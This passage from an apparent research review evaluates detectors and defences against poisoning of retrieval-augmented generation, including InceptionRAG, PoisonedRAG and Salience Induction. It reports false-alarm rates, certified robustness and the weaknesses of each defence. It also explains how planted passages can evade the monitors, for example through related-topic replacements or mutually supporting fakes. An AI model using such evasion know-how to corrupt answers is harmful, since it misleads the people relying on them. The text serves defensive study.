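| Average similarity | 90.4 | 20.1 | 75.4 | 2.4 |
| TopoGuard, λ₂ only | 93.2 | 26.6 | 80.8 | 5.7 |
| TopoGuard, λ₂ and entities | 95.2 | 32.6 | 80.8 | 5.6 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest set, so 50% is chance. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest sets that it flags. The threshold here is set for a target FPR of 1%.

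LlamaGuard and the judge did badly even though they received all the passages joined together, so access to the whole set was not enough. But LlamaGuard is designed to detect harmful content, which these passages did not contain. The claim that TopoGuard catches 21 times as many attacks as LlamaGuard is therefore less impressive than the comparison with average similarity, where the ratio is about 1.6. The judge could write at most five tokens, and it flagged no attacks and no honest sets, so it probably gave much the same reply every time. The comparison does not show whether a stronger model with room to reason would detect the false connection.

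### How many alarms would be real

An AUROC of 95.2% sounds close to a solution, but attacks are presumably rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 queries there would be 100 attacks, and at 32.6% recall the detector would catch about 33 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 honest queries, or 999. The share of alarms that are real is then

32.6 / (32.6 + 999) ≈ 3.2%

About 67 attacks would get through without an alarm. At the recall measured on MuSiQue, only about one alarm in 180 would be real.

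The detector did slightly better than this in the HotpotQA test. With a threshold set on separate development data, it flagged 0.44% of honest sets in the test data. At that rate, about 7% of flagged sets would actually be misleading.

Refusing to answer flagged questions would therefore mostly affect honest users. Dahal and Xiong suggest warning the model about claims that join documents, searching again, or sending flagged questions to a slower checker. The last option is practical because TopoGuard takes less than a millisecond per query, not counting the embeddings, and the checker would handle only about 1% of traffic. But the checker could not catch the two thirds of attacks that TopoGuard misses.

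### What the graph score assumes

Dahal and Xiong made each test attack by replacing one of the two genuine documents with one that was on a relevant topic but semantically disconnected from the remaining document, which is the property their detector looks for. They also give a mathematical guarantee that errors shrink exponentially as the number of sentences grows, though they call one step of the proof heuristic. The guarantee assumes that attacks have low conductance, meaning that little of the graph's weight has to be cut to split it, and that honest sets have much higher conductance. For example, if honest sets had a conductance of at least 0.6, attacks would need one of 0.09 or less. The guarantee covers noise in the embeddings, but not whether real attacks would be disconnected.

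Many misleading passages would be related to the genuine ones. In the pump example, the notice about Bristol and the genuine product page both concern Corvane, so they share an entity and probably some vocabulary. *InceptionRAG* also plants a linking passage that names both the stand-in and the real subject, which could connect the graph. When Dahal and Xiong drew the replacement document from the same topic as the genuine one, recall fell to 1.4%.

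Adding connecting text between unrelated documents raised the share of attacks that the recommended version caught from 33.0% to 37.5% in one test and 53.3% in another. One reason is that the added text shared few named entities with the documents it was supposed to connect, whereas a linking passage written for a particular question would name entities from both. Part of the rise may also come from the extra length. When the researchers increased the context from six sentences to ten without resetting the threshold, the false positive rates of the three versions they tried rose from 1% to between 5.2% and 6.5%.

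A test with PoisonedRAG's text also casts doubt on what the score detects. The λ₂ version had an AUROC of 45.5%, slightly worse than chance, when one of six sentences was planted, and 94.6% when three were. Both cases used the same kind of direct false claim, so the score seems to respond to an even mixture of two sources, whether or not the model has to combine anything.

Honest questions can look disconnected too. The researchers measured the gap between two documents as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their average embeddings:

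| Average gap between documents | Honest sets | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.539 | 0.881 |
| MuSiQue | 0.717 | 0.917 |
| MuSiQue, most distant quarter of honest sets | 0.947 | |

The most distant quarter of honest MuSiQue questions had a wider average gap than the attacks. The recommended version wrongly flagged 3.4% of that quarter and none of the rest. All of its false positives on HotpotQA were also in the most distant quarter. The HotpotQA check used only bridge questions, whose documents share an entity by design. A comparison question may need two articles with no entity in common, so the false positive rate could be higher on those.

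The graph also contained only the two supporting documents, or one of them and its replacement. A real top-k list includes distractors, which can split an honest set into several groups.

### Detectors based on retrieval scores

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong tested graph detectors on retrieved top-five lists, alongside three detectors that use only the retriever's scores. One measures a gap between scores, another their overall spread, and the third the lowest score. The authors used 500 clean queries to set each detector's threshold for a nominal 1% false positive rate, and the system declined to answer whenever a detector raised an alarm.

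The table shows how many target answers the two contrast detectors intercepted when the attack was PoisonedRAG.

| Detector | HotpotQA, 1 planted | HotpotQA, 5 planted | Natural Questions, 1 planted | Natural Questions, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

A single planted passage stands out because it matches the question far more closely than the genuine passages around it. When there are five, they fill the whole retrieved list on HotpotQA with similarly high scores, leaving no contrast to detect. The gap detector failed in the same way with Mistral 7B as the generator, falling from 78 of 80 attacks intercepted to 0 of 100, and when the researchers changed how the retriever encoded and compared passages.

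With five planted passages, the lowest retrieval score in a poisoned list was higher than the lowest score in every clean list. This difference could have exposed the attack, but the detectors' rule treated unusually low scores as suspicious. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse the rule after seeing the results, since that would have fitted the detector to the attack. An operator could instead decide in advance to flag lists with unusually high or low scores, though this would cause more false alarms.

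The graph detectors did poorly at both levels. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, they caught at most 9 of 60 target answers, even at a 20% false positive rate. TopoGuard was designed for a different attack from PoisonedRAG, so a fairer test is the 311-question trial in which a planted passage had to work with a genuine one. The graph detectors caught none of its 27 successful attacks. The gap detector caught 10, including two of the seven that met the strict compositional criterion, and the spread detector caught eight, also including two of those seven. With the BGE retriever, no detector caught any of the 18 successful attacks.

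Retrieval-score detectors can catch some compositional attacks, probably because the planted passage is written to match the question closely. They do not check what the passages imply together.

### Attention and influential words

A detector with access to the generator can examine which passages affect the answer. AVFilter adds up the attention from the answer to the most-attended words in each passage and computes each passage's share of the total. Choudhary and colleagues reason that if a few planted passages override a majority of genuine passages, they should receive a disproportionate share of the attention.

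These detection methods assume that planted passages are a minority, that the genuine ones agree, and that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. A multi-hop question may not meet the last assumption. If only the Leeds profile gives Corvane's address, a correct answer depends heavily on that passage, and a filter that removes passages for receiving too much attention may remove the one containing the answer.

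Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested attention on the three multi-hop sets. Their detector, D-SCAN, measures how widely the generator spreads its attention across documents, using the entropy

H = −Σ wₖ log wₖ

where wₖ is document k's share of the attention after adjusting for length. With five documents and an even spread, H is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If two of them take 45% each, it falls to about 1.06. D-SCAN combines this with similar measures for individual words in a simple classifier trained on labelled examples.

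The researchers replaced two of five genuine passages with PoisonedRAG text and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times. D-SCAN's AUROC was 93.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 90.6% on MuSiQue and 83.3% on HotpotQA. With one answer per question, which is closer to ordinary use, its AUROC fell to 87.4%, 88.1% and 80.1%. Asking Qwen2.5 7B whether the context was poisoned gave an AUROC of 78.8% on HotpotQA, slightly below D-SCAN's, but larger Qwen models did worse.

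These results are for multi-hop questions, but PoisonedRAG is not a compositional attack. In a compositional attack, the model has to draw on at least two passages, as it does with an honest chain. The attention patterns for the attack and the honest chain may therefore be harder to tell apart than in this test.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look at single words instead. Their detector, TRACE, measures how much a small change to each word's embedding would alter the probability that the model begins an answer with a fixed phrase:

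influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the document text, xᵢ is one token's embedding and y is the fixed phrase. TRACE takes the most influential words from each passage, ignoring common words and those in the question, and keeps any that recur across enough passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of the remaining words in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

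At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95.3% to 97.7% of PoisonedRAG attacks on HotpotQA with three models and five planted passages per question. A more balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks across three test sets and wrongly flagged 13.2% of queries that were not attacked. If one query in 1,000 were attacked, fewer than 1% of the queries flagged at this setting would be real attacks.

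TRACE detects agreement on an answer, so it can also flag honest passages that agree. Chen and colleagues collected 17 honest sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and the balanced setting flagged 39.2% of them across three models. Because it relies on agreement, TRACE is also poorly suited to detecting an attack that splits its claim across passages. The balanced setting first requires an influential word to recur in at least four of the five passages, whereas *InceptionRAG* needs the target answer in only one. The five hints in Micro-Collaborative Poisoning might be easier to detect, since they all favour the same answer, but nobody has tested this.

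### Checking whether the passages support the conclusion

Hu and colleagues built Grounded Monitor in response to their own Generative Montage attack. It examines how the evidence relates to a particular claim, whereas the detectors described so far look for signs that someone has tampered with the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post by whether it establishes the claim if accurate, makes the claim plausible without establishing it, counts against the claim, or is irrelevant. For example, an official closure notice would establish the claim that an airport has closed, while reports of stranded passengers would only make it plausible.

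The monitor uses the labels to compute a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the feed promotes the claim. It raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim. The protected model still receives the whole feed, along with a warning that the monitor found no direct support for the claim, and it may answer "uncertain".

The alarm went off for 144 of 158 attack feeds (91.1%) and for seven of 158 feeds of ordinary posts about the same events (4.4%). But the ordinary feeds were easy to tell from the attacks because they hardly promoted the claims. A harder comparison used 80 true claims that the researchers had promoted with the same montage procedure. The monitor found direct support for the claim in only 38.8% of these feeds. Most of the other 61.2% would probably trigger a false alarm, because these feeds promoted their claims almost as strongly as the attacks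 did.

Hu and colleagues then measured how often four models made the right decision, which meant accepting the 80 true claims and not accepting the 158 rumours. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 points with the real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in a version with fictional names and newly written posts.

Those gains reflect both the warning and the new option to answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour. Rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims, so a model that accepted no claims would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the fictional version, and each scored lower with the real names. The monitor clearly made the models less likely to accept claims, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence that it helped them tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

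For multi-hop questions, the monitor's main problem is that it never combines posts. It uses earlier posts only to work out what a later one refers to. In the pump example, the product page shows who makes the pump and the profile shows that Corvane is in Leeds, but neither alone shows where the pump's maker is based. If the classifier applied its labels strictly, it would label both passages as merely making the answer plausible, and the monitor would raise an alarm about a correct conclusion.

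The experiment offers little evidence on how often this would happen, since 90% of the true claims stated a single fact. Only eight were interpretations of the evidence, and the monitor found direct support for two of them.

Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to identify the premises a conclusion needs, trace each one to a source and check the steps between them. For the pump, it would check that both passages refer to the same Corvane and that no premise is missing. This should clear honest two-step answers while still flagging the Merabet case, where no post established that he was the first to die.

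But the extended monitor would also clear *InceptionRAG*, because the attack's conclusion follows from the planted passages and the error is in the premises. The existing monitor could flag the attack because no single passage states the conclusion, but it could flag many honest multi-hop answers for the same reason. To distinguish the attack from honest answers, a checker would need to verify that the conclusion follows and that each premise is true, and verifying the premises requires evidence from outside the retrieved set.

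## Defences that change how passages are combined

A detector tries to remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. Other defences leave the passages in place and limit how they can influence one another or the answer. These defences can work without identifying the planted passages, but legitimate multi-hop answers also depend on combining information from several passages.

### Answering from each passage separately

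Zhang and colleagues designed HODOR to defend against their own *InceptionRAG* attack. With HODOR, the model answers from each document alone, and the system returns the majority answer. Ten documents therefore take ten model calls instead of one.

This suits the *Chicago Fire* question. The planted linking passage contains no number, so it can't produce a vote for 26. The passage about the invented *Seattle Fire* could produce one if the model confuses the titles. If three genuine passages state the real count and the rest give no answer, the real count still wins by at least three votes to one.

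The pump question is different because no single passage contains the whole answer:

| Passages retrieved | Answer when read together | Answer when read one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Product page, Leeds profile, pump reviews | Leeds | Cannot tell, from every passage |
| The same passages plus the false Bristol notice | Bristol, if the attack works | Cannot tell, from every passage |

Isolation blocks the false inference because the product page gives no address and the Bristol notice doesn't mention the pump. It also blocks the correct answer, because the Leeds profile doesn't mention the pump either. The model could still guess from an address alone, but then Leeds and Bristol would get one vote each.

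Zhang and colleagues report that HODOR consistently lowered the attack's success rate across test sets and models. They also report that it caused a "marked accuracy drop" on HotpotQA when there was no attack, because the model could no longer combine evidence from several passages.

HODOR votes only on the whole question, but splitting the question before voting might preserve more of this ability. The system could vote on who makes the pump, then on where Corvane has its head office, and each step would need only one passage. Leeds and Bristol would still tie on the second step, but the system would at least find the conflict.

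### RobustRAG's guarantee

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had already used isolation to obtain a mathematical guarantee. Their system, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups, and the model answers from each group separately. In one version, the system counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the passages again. In the other, the system combines the next-word probabilities that the model computes from each group. Both versions limit how much one corrupted group can change the final answer.

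Suppose an attacker can add k′ passages to the retrieved set. Let a be the correct answer, and let M(r′, a) be the score for a response r′. The defence is τ-robust on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the attacker can cause

For question answering, M is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A certificate with τ = 1 therefore proves that the answer stays correct whatever the k′ passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

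On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. RobustRAG had certificates for 38% of the questions, and ordinary RAG had none. Most of these experiments allowed one planted passage among ten. RobustRAG may still answer a question correctly under a real attack without a certificate for it, and it reduced the success rates of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%.

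The certificate holds for up to k′ planted passages, whatever their content, so it can cover compositional attacks. With k′ = 1, it covers an attack that combines one planted passage with a genuine one, but not *InceptionRAG*, which plants two.

It is hard to get any certificate for a multi-hop question. Xiang and colleagues point out that a robust answer is possible only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Once the system isolates the passages in groups, a group is useful only if the model can answer from that group alone. Answering the pump question requires both the product page and the Leeds profile, so neither alone would produce a vote for Leeds.

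Larger groups help only a little. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages in random order and divides them into groups of ω neighbours. The chance that two particular passages share a group is

(ω − 1) / 9

The chance that both necessary passages share a group is 11% for groups of two and 44% for groups of five. But groups of five leave only two groups, one of which a single planted passage would corrupt. With groups of two, a planted passage that ranks first pushes every genuine passage down one place, which splits every original pair. Even when both necessary passages share a group, they produce only one correct vote.

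The three test sets were RealtimeQA, Natural Questions and a biography-writing task. None of them focuses on multi-hop questions, so the certified accuracy may not carry over to multi-hop questions.

### Separating documents inside the model

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, use a weaker form of separation. In an ordinary language model, each token can attend to every earlier token, so the model's processing of one document depends on the documents before it. Sparse Document Attention removes this dependence. A token can attend to an earlier token only if at least one of these conditions holds:

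- both tokens are in the same document
- the earlier token is in the task instructions
- the later token is in the question or the answer

The last condition lets the answer tokens read every document, so the model can still join facts. In the toy transformer that Guo and colleagues studied, both lookups happened at the final symbol, and the earlier processing only tagged the symbols within each pair. That method would still work with attention between documents blocked if each pair were in its own document. But the model can no longer connect documents as it reads them, for example by processing the Leeds profile as a description of the pump's maker.

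Dekel and colleagues measured the cost on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with no attack, giving the models only the documents needed for each answer.

| Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention | Sparse attention after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 78 | 71 | 92 |
| Qwen 7B | 78 | 75 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 73 | 80 |

The loss was three to seven points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 other HotpotQA questions recovered it. The paper reports no results for a model fine-tuned with ordinary attention, so Llama's rise to 92% may mostly reflect practice on the same kind of question. Some HotpotQA questions allow shortcuts, and there were no distractors. Still, the results suggest that models can answer most of these questions without attention between documents.

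Sparse attention helped most against attacks that planted a single document. On HotpotQA, when Llama read five documents, one of them planted by PoisonedRAG, sparse attention cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 41% and raised accuracy from 15% to 23%. With one planted document among ten, the success rate fell from 66% to 28%. With two among five, it fell only from 77% to 63%.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the improvement from sparse attention partly to preventing planted text from corrupting the model's representation of genuine documents. But in their main single-document test, the planted document came last. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so it couldn't have changed how the model represented the genuine documents. Sparse attention must have helped in another way in that test, perhaps by preventing the planted document from drawing on the genuine text before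 it.

Every planted document in these tests stated the whole false answer. With this defence, the model could still attend to both planted premises in *InceptionRAG* while generating its answer, and combine them as it can combine two genuine facts. The defence also requires control over the model's attention, so an operator can't add it to a model available only through a commercial interface.

### Evening out the presentation

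Salience Induction makes the wrong entity stand out within a document, so neither isolation nor a barrier between documents addresses it directly. Zhou and colleagues designed a defence called Salience Normalization, which processes each retrieved document before the model reads it:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Shuffle the sentences.
3. Remove headings, bold type, lists and other formatting.
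4. Delete words that express certainty or doubt, using a list of 40 entries.
5. Weaken strong descriptions of relationships, using 22 patterns. For example, "is the primary subsidiary of" becomes "is a subsidiary of".

This takes less than 50 milliseconds per document and requires no calls to a language model. The table compares it with other defences on the 144 questions from the main Salience Induction test.

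| Defence | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Voting over repeated runs | 75.7 | 98.6 |
| Paraphrasing each document | 50.7 | 88.9 |
| Summarising each document | 39.6 | 77.8 |
| Salience Normalization | 15.3 | 94.4 |
| Salience Normalization, adaptive attacker | 23.6 | 94.4 |

Zhou and colleagues call voting over repeated runs the strongest baseline, at 75.7%. That leaves out paraphrasing and summarising, which stopped more attacks but lowered accuracy by 11 and 22 points respectively. Unlike HODOR, voting over repeated runs gives the model the same edited documents every time, so the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

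The adaptive attacker's 23.6% is a better guide to the remaining risk than the standard attacker's 15.3%. The adaptive attacker knew the word lists and the shuffling method, and could apply the defence while preparing the edits, whereas the standard attacker prepared documents without allowing for the defence. Documents prepared without such allowance also became less effective when Zhou and colleagues moved them unchanged to other agents, so almost any change to the input might have caused part of the fall to 15.3%.

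Leaving out the step that weakens descriptions of relationships raised the attack success rate the most, from 15.3% to 36.1%. Leaving out the shuffling raised it to 27.8%, and keeping words of certainty and doubt raised it to 18.1%.

Accuracy on clean questions fell by 5.6 points, or eight of the 144 questions. The drop could be larger for other kinds of document. Shuffling can separate "the firm" from the name it refers to, or scramble the steps of a procedure. Deleting "reportedly" turns a rumour into an assertion, and deleting "primary" may remove the detail that a question asks about. The lists cover the language of finance and medicine, the two subjects in the test, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that extending them to another field would take two to four hours of expert work.

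The method changes each document separately, so the agent can still combine facts from several documents. It can also combine false claims, because normalisation does not check whether a premise is true.

### Answers that a defence introduces

A defence can stop the target answer on some questions and cause it on others. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong measure both effects by running each question with clean and with poisoned retrieval, in each case with and without the defence.

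Under poisoned retrieval, let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the target answer, and J the share on which it introduces one. The net reduction is

N = P − J

Counting only the prevented answers would leave out J. The evaluation also includes H, the change in target answers on the clean corpus, because a defence can introduce the attacker's answer even without an attack.

The researchers tested three defences with Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from each of two datasets. KeywordAgg is their adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword version. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining text and its own knowledge. The third defence prompts the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Because the researchers adapted KeywordAgg and TrustRAG to a common set-up, the results may not match those of the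 original systems.

In each cell, the first number counts answers that contain the target string, and the second counts those that GPT-4o-mini judged to endorse it.

| Contains target / endorses target, out of 100 | No defence | KeywordAgg | Caution prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 planted | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 planted | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
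| Natural Questions, 1 planted | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| Natural Questions, 5 planted | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, string matching showed that TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20, so the net reduction, N, was zero. However, the number of answers judged to endorse the target fell from 35 to 11. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed pairs and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target but questioned or rejected it.

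The judge was uncertain about nine undefended answers and ten TrustRAG answers in that test. Even if all ten TrustRAG answers were endorsements and none of the nine undefended ones were, TrustRAG would have reduced the number of endorsements from 35 to 21.

The caution prompt instead raised endorsements from 35 to 61. Counting all nine uncertain answers from the undefended system as endorsements would raise its total only to 44, so they can't explain this increase either. The paper doesn't establish why the prompt backfired, but it shows that telling a model to distrust bad evidence can do harm.

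KeywordAgg roughly halved endorsements on Natural Questions with one planted passage but barely changed them on HotpotQA. This may be because it processes each passage in isolation. A PoisonedRAG passage gives a complete answer by itself, but the genuine passages for a multi-hop question may each give none, so the planted passage can be the only one that contributes a usable answer.

It is unclear whether TrustRAG preserved most of the correct answers to clean questions or lost many of them. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 147 of TrustRAG's answers uncertain. Without the defence, it had marked 87 answers correct. With TrustRAG, it marked the answers to 20 of those 87 questions correct, five incorrect and 62 uncertain. Exact matching also had problems because TrustRAG's answers were long, with a median of about 170 words.

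Dahal and Xiong also tried the defences in their 311-question trial, where the undefended system gave 27 target answers, seven of them strict compositional cases.

| Defence | Target answers prevented | Strict cases prevented | Target answers introduced | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 13 | 6 of 7 | 11 | 25 |
| Caution prompt | 12 | 6 of 7 | 6 | 21 |
| TrustRAG | 10 | 6 of 7 | 20 | 37 |

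All three defences stopped most of the strict cases, but the target string appeared in more answers with TrustRAG than with no defence. These counts use only string matching, so some of the 20 introduced answers may have mentioned the target only to reject it, as happened in the HotpotQA test. Seven strict cases are also too few to rank the defences.

### Checking premises before joining them

A defence could require evidence for each fact before letting the model combine them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Cordon-MAS*. They argue that a model may notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In one of their tests, telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information only lowered attack success from 34% to 24%.

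Their system keeps the original documents away from the component that writes the answer. An extractor turns the documents into short factual claims, each labelled with its source. An auditor compares the claims and gives each a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer changes without the claim. S is the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. Another component then checks whether the remaining claims can answer the question, and if they can, the system writes an answer from them. The writer receives all the approved claims together, so unlike HODOR it can combine two facts.

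With no defence, the attack succeeded on 28.6% of HotpotQA questions. The rate fell to 6.1% with RobustRAG and 0.0% with Cordon-MAS. The exact zero is not very informative, because the test used about 50 questions per dataset and the full Cordon-MAS system had a 7% rate on HotpotQA in a separate ablation. Removing the auditor in that ablation raised the rate to 43%.

The system also answered only 40% of clean HotpotQA questions, the lowest share among the five datasets. The risk score may explain this, because multi-hop answers often depend on a claim that appears in only one document. In the pump example, only the product page names Corvane as the maker, so the claim has no support from other documents and S is 0. If removing the claim changes the answer substantially, I might be 0.8. R is then also 0.8, and the auditor rejects a true and necessary premise.

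The same calculation could reject the premises in *InceptionRAG*, but it favours claims that sources agree on, even when those sources are dishonest. When several planted documents supported one another, they passed the audit 70.3% of the time. Recording where a claim came from helps only if the system can determine whether two sources are independent.

*Socrates-RAG* instead has the model identify an unresolved premise that would decide between competing answers, search for it, and use the result in the next query. In the pump example, it would first identify the pump's maker and then look for an authoritative record of that company's address. The system answers only if the cited pages include either an authoritative record that gives the answer directly, or an authoritative bridge record and the final record it leads to. Otherwise it declines to answer.

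The test used 48 fictional cases, half of them with two hops. Each began with several pages supporting the same false answer, while the decisive records were elsewhere in the corpus. The comparison system used the same language model and release rule but wrote ordinary search queries. Both systems could search twice.

| Correct answers | One-hop cases | Two-hop cases |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-directed search | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
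| Ordinary search queries | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The whole difference between the systems came from two-hop cases. In seven of the eight cases that only the premise-directed system solved, its first search found the bridge, and its second used that bridge to find the final record. The ordinary queries kept returning copies of the false claim. Premise-directed search gave no wrong answers and the comparison system gave one, which suggests that the release rule they shared prevented many errors.

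Adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which couldn't search further, answered none of the 48 cases correctly. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, while TrustRAG gave 24 wrong answers and declined the other 24. No method of combining the initial passages could have recovered a fact that was absent from all of them.

Premise-directed search produced nearly twice as much model output as ordinary search and took about 60% longer. Authoritative records were unusually easy to recognise in the cases, which had signed registers and explicit links to the next record. The release rule uses only the text of the documents, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapted to it. On the open web, a system would also need to tell genuine records from imitations.
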